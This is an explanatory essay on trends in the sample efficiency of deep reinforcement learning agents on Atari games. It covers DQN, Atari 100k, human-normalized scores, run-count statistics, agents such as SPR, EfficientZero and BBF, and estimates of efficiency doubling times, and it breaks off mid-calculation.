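# Trends in the Sample Efficiency of Deep Reinforcement Learning on Atari

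## Frames, human-normalized scores and error bars

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, chooses an action, may receive a reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered neural network to make those choices. An agent's sample efficiency is one divided by the amount of interaction it needs to reach a given score, so an agent that reaches the same score with half the interaction is twice as efficient.

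Games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, have been a standard benchmark for sample efficiency since 2015. That year, the company DeepMind published DQN (Deep Q-Network), an agent that learned dozens of the games from the screen image, after more than five weeks of continuous play on each one. By 2023, an agent named BBF could roughly match DQN's scores after two hours of play per game. Calculating a rate of progress from those two figures takes care, because researchers count play in different units, measure skill against a human reference that is weaker than it sounds, and often base their results on a handful of training runs.

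### The emulator and the agent

Researchers run the games on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software emulator of the Atari console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the set-up. An action is a joystick direction with or without a press of the button, and the reward is normally the change in the game's score. The emulator produces 60 screen images, called frames, per second. Most agents choose an action and hold it for four frames, and each such decision is called a step.

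DQN's network takes four recent screen images as input and puts out one number for each available action: an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. Later reward counts for slightly less, since each step of delay multiplies it by 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, so that it keeps trying things. Learning then consists of making the estimates consistent with one another. If an action brings a reward r and leads to a new screen, the estimate for that action should have been

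r + 0.99 × (the highest estimate at the new screen),

and each learning update shifts the network a little toward that value.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced DQN in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They ran these updates on batches of 32 examples drawn at random from a replay buffer, a memory of the latest million steps, rather than on the play as it came in. Consecutive screens of a game look nearly alike, and training on them in order can make a network unstable, which the random draws help prevent. The buffer matters for sample efficiency because it lets the agent learn from the same moment of play many times. When DeepMind switched it off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

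An agent's replay ratio is the number of learning updates it makes per step of new experience. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023), which introduced BBF, gives DQN's ratio as 0.25, or one update for every four steps. With batches of 32, each step is used in about eight updates on average before it leaves the replay buffer. BBF's ratio is 8. Extra updates take computing time but no additional play, so part of any gain in sample efficiency may come from substituting computing for play. The ratio is an incomplete measure of this substitution because it leaves out batch size. EfficientZero, a rival agent from 2021, has a ratio of 1.2, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so it reuses its experience about as intensively.

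*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six separate improvements to DQN into one agent, and much of the later work on DQN builds on that agent. Some of the improvements mattered far more than others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out prioritized replay, which replays valuable experiences more often, and multi-step learning, which counts several steps of actual reward before using an estimate. Removing either one caused a large drop in scores.

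### Counting play

DQN's budget was 200 million frames per game:

200,000,000 ÷ 60 = 3,333,333 seconds ≈ 926 hours ≈ 38.6 days.

Atari 100k, the usual benchmark for sample efficiency, allows an agent 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. At four frames a step that is 400,000 frames:

400,000 ÷ 60 = 6,667 seconds ≈ 111 minutes.

DQN therefore had 500 times as much play. Confusing frames with steps makes this figure wrong by a factor of four, and the original paper makes the mistake easy. Mnih and colleagues wrote that they trained for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of play, but 50 million console frames last only 9.6 days. The two figures agree only if the paper counted the frames on which the agent acted and left out the three skipped after each one. The 50 million frames in that paper are the same amount of play as the 200 million in nearly every later one.

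Another problem with the 200 million figure is that it measures how many frames DeepMind gave DQN, not how many DQN needed. Machado and colleagues reran the agent on 60 games, with five runs each, and checked its scores at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. It scored highest at 200 million on only 35 games, and did significantly better at 200 million than at 100 million on only 18. They acknowledge that five runs make a weak test, so it may have missed some real gains. Still, computing a rate of progress from budgets alone credits later agents with saving frames that were improving DQN little.

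### Counting skill

Raw scores are useless for comparison across games, since a good score is a dozen points in Boxing and tens of thousands in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues put the games on a common scale, the human-normalized score:

100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

Random play gets 0% and the human reference 100%. BBF's published average on Alien is 1173.2, which gives (1173.2 − 227.8) / (7127.7 − 227.8) = 945.4 / 6899.9, or 14%. On Breakout it is (370.6 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 368.9 / 28.8, or 1,281%. These are the first eight games in the table that Schwarzer and colleagues published:

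| Game | Random | Human | BBF | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7127.7 | 1173.2 | 14% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1719.5 | 244.6 | 14% |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 2098.5 | 361% |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8503.3 | 3946.1 | 45% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 732.9 | 97% |
| Battle Zone | 2360.0 | 37187.5 | 24459.8 | 63% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 85.8 | 714% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 370.6 | 1,281% |

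How good is BBF on these eight games? The median, halfway between Battle Zone and Bank Heist, is about 80%. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest, here Asterix, Battle Zone, Bank Heist and Assault, which comes to about 142%. The plain mean is about 324%, and Breakout alone supplies half of that. So BBF is a bit worse than the human, clearly better, or three times as good, depending on the summary. (In real use the IQM pools every run of every game. One average per game keeps the arithmetic short.)

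The choice of aggregate can also change which agent ranks higher. Over all 26 games in the same table, EfficientZero has the higher median (112% to 92%), while BBF has the higher mean (225% to 195%) and a slightly higher IQM (104.5% to 102%). EfficientZero's figures come from three runs per game and BBF's from 50, so I would not draw conclusions from the IQM gap.

IRIS, another agent in the table, has a mean of 105% and a median of 29%. It beats the human on average, but on a typical game it closes less than a third of the gap between random and human scores.

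None of these summaries captures total failure on a game well. BBF's normalized score on Private Eye is 0.02%, and it could drop to zero without changing the median or the IQM. The optimality gap does capture such failures, since it averages the shortfall below 100%, counting scores above 100% as no shortfall. On the eight games in the table it is about 33%, nearly all of it from Alien, Amidar, Asterix and Battle Zone.

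### What 100% stands for

The human reference scores come from a single professional games tester. Mnih and colleagues let the tester practice each game for about two hours, then averaged the tester's scores over around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing or saving. They counted 75% of the tester's score as human level, which DQN reached on 29 of 49 games. The tester's scores have since become standard in the field, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them for each game.

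The human reference scores are low in some games. In Breakout, the human tester averaged 30.5 points, while clearing a single screen of bricks is worth 448. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that beating such scores does not make an agent superhuman. They collected the human world records for 58 games and converted them to human-normalized scores. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow. When the scale was reset so that the world records equaled 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%.

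They are right about the word "superhuman", but their objection matters less when the scale is used to measure sample efficiency, which mainly requires a fixed score that different agents can reach. World records also come from sessions of many hours, while a standard evaluation stops the agent after 30 minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) kept the tester's scale in its main results for that reason. The tester's average also reflects a known amount of practice, which is close to what Atari 100k allows an agent.

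### Rules of play

Two agents can be compared at the same budget and on the same scale but have played under different rules. The original emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can exploit this by memorizing a sequence of button presses without learning to respond to the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that records every sequence it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. After 50 million frames, it scored 1,432 on Space Invaders, more than twice DQN's 673.

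Their remedy was sticky actions, where the emulator has a 25% probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one, which disrupts memorized sequences. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 148 on Space Invaders and from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix. DQN scored 687 on Space Invaders and went from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix. Sticky actions thus penalize memorization while having little effect on agents that react to what is on the screen.

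Machado and colleagues also asked for smaller common rules. Training episodes should end when the game is over, not when the agent loses a life. Researchers should tune their settings on one group of games and test on another. They should report average scores at fixed points during training, whereas DeepMind had reported DQN's score at its best point. Toromanoff and colleagues added the time limit on each episode to this list. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit yields about six times the score of a five-minute one.

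When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, its median score on the world-record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules, so a change of protocol can hide, or be mistaken for, about two years of progress. They had the resources for only one run on most games, but on the 14 games with five runs the median varied by only about 0.2 points. Atari 100k does not use sticky actions, but this seems harmless for BBF, since Schwarzer and colleagues saw no significant loss in performance when they turned them on.

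### How many runs

Training the same agent twice on the same game gives different scores, because the network starts from random weights and the agent explores partly at random. DeepMind's original DQN results came from one run per game. Atari 100k papers up to 2021 mostly used three or five runs per game, and a few used 10 or 20.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much chance affects scores based on only a few runs. They trained five published agents, plus a variant of one of them, 100 times on each of the 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs. To simulate a study with fewer runs, they drew a few at random from the 100 and computed the median score. They repeated this 100,000 times to see how widely the medians varied.

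Scores varied widely between runs. A reliable estimate of the median took closer to 50 or 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 commonly assumed to be enough. With five runs per game, the 95% confidence interval for the lead of the agent SPR over the agent DrQ ran from −9 to +18 percentage points, so it was unclear which was better.

Medians from few runs are also biased, because noise changes the order of the games and the score in the middle of the noisy order may differ from the true median. SPR's expected median changed by 3 points between five runs and 100, more than a third of its 8-point lead over the DrQ variant. The IQM was much steadier. Between three runs and 100, SPR's IQM changed by 0.6 points, while its median changed by 5.

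Some published rankings did not hold up. OTR and DER are both versions of Rainbow adapted to learn from little play. OTR had the better reported score, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be the better agent. The case of CURL is clearer, and the problem there was mainly the scoring method, which more runs would not have fixed. CURL's reported score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, its score was far above CURL's published result, and DER was the stronger agent when both were scored the same way.

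Since few laboratories can pay for 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommended replacing the median with the IQM, and reporting an interval around it computed with the stratified bootstrap. For each game, one draws as many scores as there are runs, at random and with repeats allowed, then computes the IQM of all the drawn scores together. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They also recommended performance profiles, curves that show what share of all runs exceeds each possible score. A profile shows whether an agent improved across all games or only on those that were already easy.

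The intervals are too narrow with three runs per game and become reliable at about ten. They also cover only the randomness of training on a fixed set of games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, the uncertainty was much larger, which matters to anyone who wants to generalize from 26 Atari games to learning in general.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have adopted the recommended statistics more readily than the recommended number of runs. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports nearly all of the statistics, including the IQM with its bootstrap interval, profiles and the optimality gap. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the IQM and intervals, citing Agarwal and colleagues as best practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the IQM and profiles because games like Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate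 a mean, but its profiles use five runs per game. *JEDI* (2026) also has five runs, and reports the mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) computes its intervals from 50,000 resamples of just three runs per game, and resampling can't make up for having so few runs. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) does better, with ten runs at a budget of 10 million frames, and its interval for Rainbow's IQM is only 60% to 62%.

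*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that doesn't use Atari, trained its agents 20 times on each of eight tasks. The margin of error on the final score was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank little after that. On two tasks the margin was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first few runs happened to produce similar scores. Averaging over 26 games makes an Atari result considerably more stable, but three runs can still give a small interval by chance.

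Copied baselines remain a weakness even when a paper uses better statistics. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals from five runs for its own agent and several others, but it copies the scores of the strongest competitor, DreamerV3, from the original DreamerV3 paper, without intervals. It also lists an IQM of 43% for SPR, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues reported 34% from 100 runs per game. The difference could come from the code or the evaluation as easily as from luck. A plot of both figures by year of publication would show a nine-point improvement, even though both are for the same 2021 agent.

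## Comparing agents after two hours of play

One way to track progress is to compare the scores that successive agents reach after the same amount of play. Researchers have done this with Atari 100k since 2019. In that time, the best interquartile mean (IQM) on the benchmark has risen from roughly 18% of the human reference to just over 100%. Part of that rise comes from more computation, which the benchmark does not limit.

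### The rules

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced the budget of 100,000 steps and the set of 26 games. An agent learns each game separately, with no limit on the number of learning updates or the size of its network.

The 26 games are easier for agents than Atari as a whole, because Kaiser and colleagues kept only those on which Rainbow or their own agent, SimPLe, did better than random play within 100,000 steps. This rule excludes games like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that explores at random almost never makes the long series of correct moves needed to score its first points. The rule is sensible for comparing learning speeds, since a game on which every agent scores zero can't be used to compare them, but it also slightly favored SimPLe. One very hard game, Private Eye, was still included, and BBF barely scores on it.

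### A learned simulator against more frequent updates

SimPLe learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the game's next screen and reward from the last four screens and an action. In each round of training, the agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, the world model trains on the recordings, and the agent practices for at least 800,000 steps inside the model. Errors build up as the model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions, so SimPLe restarts the simulated game about every 50 steps from a real recorded screen. By the end of training, the agent has taken 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones, about 150 for each real step.

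Kaiser and colleagues found that, on more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play as SimPLe to reach the same score. On Freeway, it needed more than ten times as much. However, they had tuned Rainbow for a million steps, which made it a weak baseline at 100,000.

Three months later, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argued that a plain replay buffer should do as well. Replaying a recorded moment gives the agent exactly what a perfect model would have predicted from there, so an imperfect model that starts from the same moments should have little to add. This argument is weaker against SimPLe, whose 50-step simulations can reach situations the agent never recorded, than against a model that predicts one step at a time. To test the argument, they changed three of Rainbow's settings. The agent updated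 once per step instead of once every four, counted 20 steps of actual reward instead of 3 before using an estimate, and began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. The resulting agent, data-efficient Rainbow (DER), matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher at 100,000, by which point it had trained on 3.2 million replayed examples.

In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) increased Rainbow's training to eight updates per step. This variant, OTRainbow (called OTR in the reruns by Agarwal and colleagues), beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games and lost on the other 13, with a median score of 20% to SimPLe's 10%. It trained within a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks. Kielak concluded that SimPLe's reported gains came from extra updates, not from its world model. Kaiser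 and colleagues later improved SimPLe, and the final version of their paper reports a 13–13 tie with both versions of Rainbow.

That concession settles the practical question, but Kielak's conclusion goes further than the evidence. SimPLe still had the highest mean, at 44% against 29% for DER and 26% for OTRainbow on the same scale. Scores on individual games also differed widely despite the tie. SimPLe scored 62,584 on Crazy Climber to OTRainbow's 21,328, but 34 on Bank Heist to OTRainbow's 182. The two methods probably learn in different ways, since they do better on such different games.

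The exchange does show how much a score depends on tuning the agent for the budget. By Kielak's figures, the Rainbow baseline used by Kaiser and colleagues had a median of 2%, so changing a few settings multiplied the score by nine. Anyone who starts a trend line from the untuned agent will count that gain as algorithmic progress.

### Predicting, then planning

In many games the score changes rarely, so the agent learns little from most steps. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPR, which builds on DER and gives the agent something to learn from at every step. The first layers of the agent's network turn each screen into a compact array of numbers, called a representation. A small extra network takes the current representation and the next five recorded actions, and predicts the next five representations.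 Training brings these predictions closer to the representations of the screens that actually followed. Unlike SimPLe, SPR does not predict pixels, and it uses its predictions only for training, not for practice or for choosing moves. SPR also randomly shifts the screens slightly and varies their colors, so that the agent learns to ignore such details.

SPR's median score was 41.5%, against 26.8% for the previous best agent, DrQ. About half of that lead came from the underlying agent. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the prediction task but kept the image augmentation, the median was still 34.6%. Removing prediction had a larger effect on the mean, which fell from 70% to 48%.

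EfficientZero combined this kind of prediction with planning. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) started from MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search possible moves before each action. The search simulates actions several moves ahead, estimates how good the resulting situations are, and concentrates on the most promising branches. The agent then trains its network to propose the actions that the search favored.

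MuZero does poorly with two hours of play, and Ye and colleagues made three changes to fix this:

- MuZero's model learns only from rewards, value estimates and the search's choices, which is too little to go on when data are scarce. EfficientZero also trains the model's predicted next state to match the representation of the real next screen, much as SPR does.
- The model predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, it is hard to foresee the exact frame on which a motionless player will lose the point, but easy to foresee that the player will lose it.
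- Old recordings show the results of actions that the agent would no longer choose. EfficientZero therefore corrects the value targets it draws from them, using a fresh estimate from the current model.

EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalized score of 194% and a median of 109%, and was the first agent to beat the human average on Atari 100k. Ye and colleagues report that DQN reached 220% and 96% after 500 times as much play. The result also fits a prediction that van Hasselt and colleagues made while criticizing SimPLe, that a learned model would be more useful for planning the next move than for generating experience to train on.

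### BBF, step by step

BBF reached the same level without planning. It builds on SR-SPR, a version of SPR that periodically resets parts of its network, which lets it make up to 16 updates per step. Schwarzer and colleagues wanted to give this agent a much larger network, but simply enlarging it made the scores collapse. A large network that trains many times on a little play tends to overfit, meaning it fits the recordings too closely and handles new situations badly. Most of BBF's components exist to prevent overfitting.

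BBF replaces DQN's three convolutional layers, which process the image, with a 15-layer network whose layers are four times as wide as usual. It makes eight updates per step of play. Every 40,000 updates (5,000 steps), it partly resets the network by giving the final layers new random weights and moving the convolutional weights halfway toward random values, compared with a fifth of the way in SR-SPR. It keeps the replay buffer, so the agent relearns the game from all its play so far, without the behavior it learned from its earliest play.

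Two settings change over the first 10,000 updates after each reset. One is the update horizon, the number of steps in multi-step learning. It shrinks from 10 to 3, because a long horizon gives fast but inaccurate learning and a short one is slower but ends up closer to the truth. The other is the discount factor for later reward (0.99 in DQN), which rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A rough measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1 / (1 − discount), so BBF goes from

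1 / 0.03 ≈ 33 steps, or about 2 seconds of play, to

1 / 0.003 ≈ 333 steps, or about 22 seconds.

Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights slightly toward zero during training, further limits overfitting. BBF also computes its learning targets with a target network, a slowly changing average of its recent networks. Earlier agents on the benchmark often left out the target network without harm, but it proved critical with a large network.

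Schwarzer and colleagues then removed the components one at a time, with 15 runs per game at replay ratios of 2 and 8. Removing the resets or SPR's prediction task made the agent much weaker, as did fixing the horizon at either 3 or 10. A fixed discount was also worse, and weight decay helped more at the higher replay ratio. Because the components depend on each other, these tests don't measure how much each contributes on its own. More updates raised the scores of both BBF and SR-SPR, but BBF led by about 45 points of IQM at every replay ratio they tried, so its lead doesn't come from more updates.

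BBF needs much less computation than its rivals. A run on one game takes ten hours on a single CPU and half of an A100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU), or roughly 5 GPU-hours. EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours but uses four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores, for roughly 34 GPU-hours. IRIS, an agent that trains inside a world model, uses half an A100 for a week, or roughly 84 GPU-hours. Even with BBF, five runs on all 26 games take 650 GPU-hours, which helps explain why so many papers report only three or five runs.

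### What an average above 100% hides

The BBF paper puts six of these agents on one scale:

| Agent | IQM | Median | Mean | Optimality gap | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 18.3% | 18.9% | 35.0% | 69.8% | 2 |
| SPR | 33.7% | 39.6% | 61.6% | 57.7% | 6 |
| IRIS | 50.1% | 28.9% | 104.6% | 51.2% | 9 |
| SR-SPR | 63.1% | 68.5% | 127.2% | 43.3% | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 102.0% | 111.6% | 194.5% | 37.1% | 14 |
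| BBF | 104.5% | 91.7% | 224.7% | 34.4% | 12 |

"Human-level" fairly describes the average performance of BBF and EfficientZero, but not their performance on a game picked at random. BBF has an IQM above 100% but beats the human tester on only 12 of the 26 games, two of them (Chopper Command and Up'n Down) by less than four percentage points. It loses many of the others by a wide margin, reaching 32% of the human level on Q*bert, 26% on Ms. Pac-Man, 23% on Hero and 3% on Seaquest. EfficientZero wins on 14 games but also does very badly on some, reaching only 5% of the human level on Frostbite.

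The two agents also do badly on different games. EfficientZero scores 306% on Asterix and 23% on Kangaroo, while BBF scores 45% and 220%. BBF scores higher on 16 games, although it beats the human on fewer games than EfficientZero does. EfficientZero was run only three times per game, so some of these differences will be luck.

### Other games and longer runs

Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 games, so its performance could have come from tuning to them. To check, they ran it on 55 games with sticky actions. The 29 additional games were considerably harder for BBF, as expected from how Kaiser and colleagues had picked the 26, but they were also harder for DQN. On both groups, BBF's score after two hours of play roughly matched DQN's final score. BBF's design choices generally helped more on the additional games than on the original 26, which is good evidence against overfitting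 to the benchmark.

The paper describes DQN as having "500 times more" play than BBF in this comparison, but it also gives DQN's play as 256 hours, which is only about 140 times BBF's. The first figure is the one to use because it matches DQN's known budget of 926 hours. The second may come from mistaking DQN's 50 million steps for frames, which would last 231 hours. Using 256 hours would understate the gain in sample efficiency by a factor of 3.6.

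The size of the gain depends on the target score and the agent used for comparison. The figure of 500 applies only to DQN's final score. Schwarzer and colleagues report that, to reach an IQM of 100% on the 26 games, BBF needs one fifth as many samples as SR-SPR and at most one sixteenth as many as a group of older agents that includes DQN and Rainbow.

A common worry about Atari 100k is that the best agent after two hours of play may not be the best after two hundred. The evidence is mixed. SimPLe's advantage over PPO, a standard model-free method, had disappeared by 500,000 steps. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained three agents for a million steps at a replay ratio of 2, SR-SPR's lead over SPR also faded, but BBF stayed ahead of both throughout. BBF passed DQN's final score before 200,000 steps, and by a million it had reached the score that Rainbow has after 20 million. Even a million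 steps is only a fiftieth of DQN's budget, so Atari 100k is not a general ranking of agents.

### The record in late 2026

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended EfficientZero to tasks with continuous ranges of actions, such as robot control. Its search samples a limited set of actions and eliminates the weaker ones in rounds. To estimate the value of a recorded situation, it averages over simulated continuations under the agent's current behavior, so the estimate no longer depends on rewards that an earlier, worse version of the agent collected. On 50 of 66 tasks from Atari 100k and two control benchmarks, the new agent beat DreamerV3, which trains on short imagined sequences inside a world model.

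Agents trained on experience generated by a world model, as SimPLe was, have improved a lot but still trailed BBF in 2023. With a replay ratio of 2 and sticky actions, BBF scored higher after 50,000 steps than IRIS and the 2023 version of DreamerV3 did after 100,000 steps without sticky actions. The model-based agents that compete with BBF use planning.

The newest attempt to improve on BBF is MeanQ-BBF, from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. It trains five BBF networks side by side, each with its own replay buffer, and averages their estimates to reduce the noise. At a replay ratio of 2 and with five runs per game, its IQM was 96%, compared with 84% for BBF. It scored higher than BBF on 15 of the 26 games and used 8.1 times as much computing. A single BBF network widened to about the same number of weights scored 72% and used 14 times as much computing as BBF,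 so size alone doesn't explain the gain.

Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes about four times as much compute and gives a published IQM of 104.5%. The MeanQ-BBF ensemble uses twice as much compute as BBF at that setting and scores lower. However, the two scores come from different laboratories, and nobody has published results for MeanQ-BBF at a replay ratio of 8, where it might do better.

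Among the agents with scores given here, BBF at a replay ratio of 8 leads on IQM, mean and optimality gap, while EfficientZero leads on the median and the number of games above the human score. EfficientZero V2 may have a higher mean than BBF, since Wang and colleagues report that it surpasses or closely matches the previous best mean on each of their benchmarks.

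## Estimating a doubling time from training curves

Atari 100k compares scores after a fixed amount of play. The trend can also be measured by counting the frames that successive agents need to reach a fixed score. Dorner (2021) did this with published results in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* and found that sample efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. Agents published up to 2023 fit the shorter end of that range, but there is little evidence for the years since then.

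### From graphs to a rate

Dorner measures sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of frames an agent needs to reach a given score. He holds the score fixed because twice the score doesn't necessarily mean twice the skill, and the next ten points may be easy in one game and hard in another. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes dividing the score by the number of frames instead. That measure has the problem Dorner avoids, and it also favors short runs because learning usually slows down as training goes on.

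Dorner's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference agent, such as DQN, and take its median human-normalized score over 57 games as the target.
2. Find the published training curve of each later agent, which plots its median score against frames, and read off where it first reaches the target.
3. At each agent's publication date, note the fewest frames that any agent had needed so far. An agent that sets no record repeats the old figure, so periods without progress count too.
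4. Fit an exponential curve to these figures.

The fitted curve has the form

S = S₀ × 2^(−t/T),

where S₀ is the number of frames at the start, t the months since then and T the doubling time. If the frames needed fall from 200 million to 50 million in 22 months, efficiency has doubled twice and T is 11 months.

Thirteen agents had curves detailed enough to use. With DQN's score as the target, the doubling time was 11 months. It was 10 months for the score of Double DQN, 15 for Dueling DQN and 18 for C51, three successors of DQN. Dorner also tried other ways of fitting the curve. One used only the agents that set a new record. Another followed the record continuously through time up to a chosen end date, and he ran it with two different dates. The results, in months:

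| Reference agent | Main estimate | New records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The method makes little difference for DQN, but for C51 the estimates run from 1.2 to 42.6 months, because the record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years. A fit to new records alone measures only that jump, while the continuous fit also includes the stagnation after it, so the continuous estimate grows until the record changes again. Moving the end date by nine months, with no new results, raised it from 25.6 to 42.6 months. For this reason, I would put little weight on the 18-month figure.

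On simulated robot-control tasks, the same procedure gave average doubling times of 11 months for agents that receive the exact state of the simulation and 5 months for agents that learn from images.

### The growth in frames

Researchers trained agents on far more frames even as the number needed to match DQN's score fell. By Dorner's count, the largest training budget rose 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, doubling every seven months. He converts this to a rise in playing time from 38.6 hours to 47.6 years. The first figure should be 38.6 days, since a rise from 38.6 hours would be 10,800-fold.

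Training had also become much faster per frame, so a laboratory that wanted a high score had little reason to use fewer frames. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, whereas MuZero trained on 20 billion in 12 hours on much more powerful hardware.

To see how much the extra frames contributed, Dorner compared how fast the best scores grew with and without a fixed number of frames. With no limit on frames, the best median score doubled about every 12 months. At exactly 200 million frames, the best score doubled about every 23 months, roughly half as fast. He concludes that about half of the progress came from more data and the other half from better algorithms and more computing.

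This split is very rough. Dorner calls the slopes fairly uncertain because each is based on only a few records, and the comparison uses doublings of the score, which he avoids elsewhere for good reason. The two parts also depend on each other. DQN would probably have gained little from billions of frames, judging by how flat its curve already was at 200 million. Newer algorithms made the additional frames useful, so some of the progress came from the algorithms and the frames together.

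### What improved between 2015 and 2018

Almost all of the efficiency gains came from off-policy agents, which can learn from play recorded under an earlier version of their own behavior and can therefore reuse old frames from a replay buffer. An on-policy agent such as PPO needs fresh play for its updates.

Dorner highlights two improvements to off-policy learning. The first, double Q-learning, corrects a bias in DQN's updates, which use the highest estimated action value at the next screen. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If two actions are both worth 10 points and the network estimates them at 9 and 11, DQN learns from the 11. Double DQN chooses the action with one network and takes its value from another, which is less likely to overestimate the same action.

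The second is better exploration, for example by adding random noise to the network's weights instead of occasionally making a random move. Its benefit may not carry over to agents trained on little gameplay. Schwarzer and colleagues removed this noise from BBF and saw no significant change in its scores, while each pass through the network took much less computation.

Progress was uneven. Agents barely improved in 2016. In 2017, C51 introduced distributional learning, in which the network predicts how likely different amounts of future reward are, not just the average. Several better agents followed quickly, including Rainbow. The efficiency record on the 57 games then stood from 2018 until at least August 2020, when Dorner stopped collecting results. Because progress was so irregular, a smooth exponential would be a poor estimate of the improvement in any single year.

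Some of the gains needed no new ideas. Retuning Rainbow for small budgets made it more than ten times as efficient at those budgets. Dorner warns that tuning has diminishing returns, so a trend that depends on it may slow.

### Weaknesses of the data

Dorner took all of his figures from other people's graphs. Scores fluctuate during training, and he recorded the first time a curve reached the target score, which may have been a chance fluctuation. The curves also rarely reached the final scores reported for the same agents. DQN had the second-largest gap, which may make the starting point look worse than it was and so exaggerate later progress. Leaving out MuZero may instead understate progress. It had a median score of 731% after 200 million frames, but Dorner could not obtain its training curves.

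Dorner also couldn't retune the old agents. Their designers had mostly aimed for high final scores, so with other settings the agents might have needed far fewer frames. If later designers cared more about efficiency, part of the trend reflects a change of goal. Dorner replies that a large effect of this kind would leave the earliest agents well above the fitted curve, and they are not. I find this only partly convincing, because it counts against a sudden change in goals but not a gradual one, which would make the whole curve steeper. In *EfficientZero*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he agreed that the early lack of interest in efficiency was a problem for the trend, and dated the growth of interest to late 2019.

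In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) provides a partial test by training seven of the older agents for 100,000 steps, all with the settings of the later agent DrQ. Dueling DQN had a median score of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 5% for IQN. C51 and IQN are newer and belong to the distributional type of agent, which had scored best at 200 million frames. The settings may have favored Dueling DQN, because DrQ is built on it, and C51 had a slightly higher mean score (31% to 29%). Still, the agents that improved the record at large budgets were not clearly better at small ones. A doubling time is therefore specific to one target score and may not hold for another.

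The measure does not count computation. The agent PQN, from *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), reaches Rainbow's median score about 50 times faster than Rainbow does, in hours instead of days, but it needs somewhat more frames, so Dorner's measure rates it slightly worse. An agent that needs fewer frames rates better, however much extra computation it uses. Dorner thought added computation explained little of the trend up to 2018, since networks had stayed the same size and most improvements added only modest work per frame. That is no longer true of the best agents, such as BBF, which makes 32 times as many updates per step as DQN and has a much larger network.

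### The rate up to 2023

BBF appeared in May 2023, 99 months after DQN, and roughly matched DQN's final score with 500 times less play. This gives

log₂(500) ≈ 9.0 doublings, and 99 / 9.0 ≈ 11 months per doubling,

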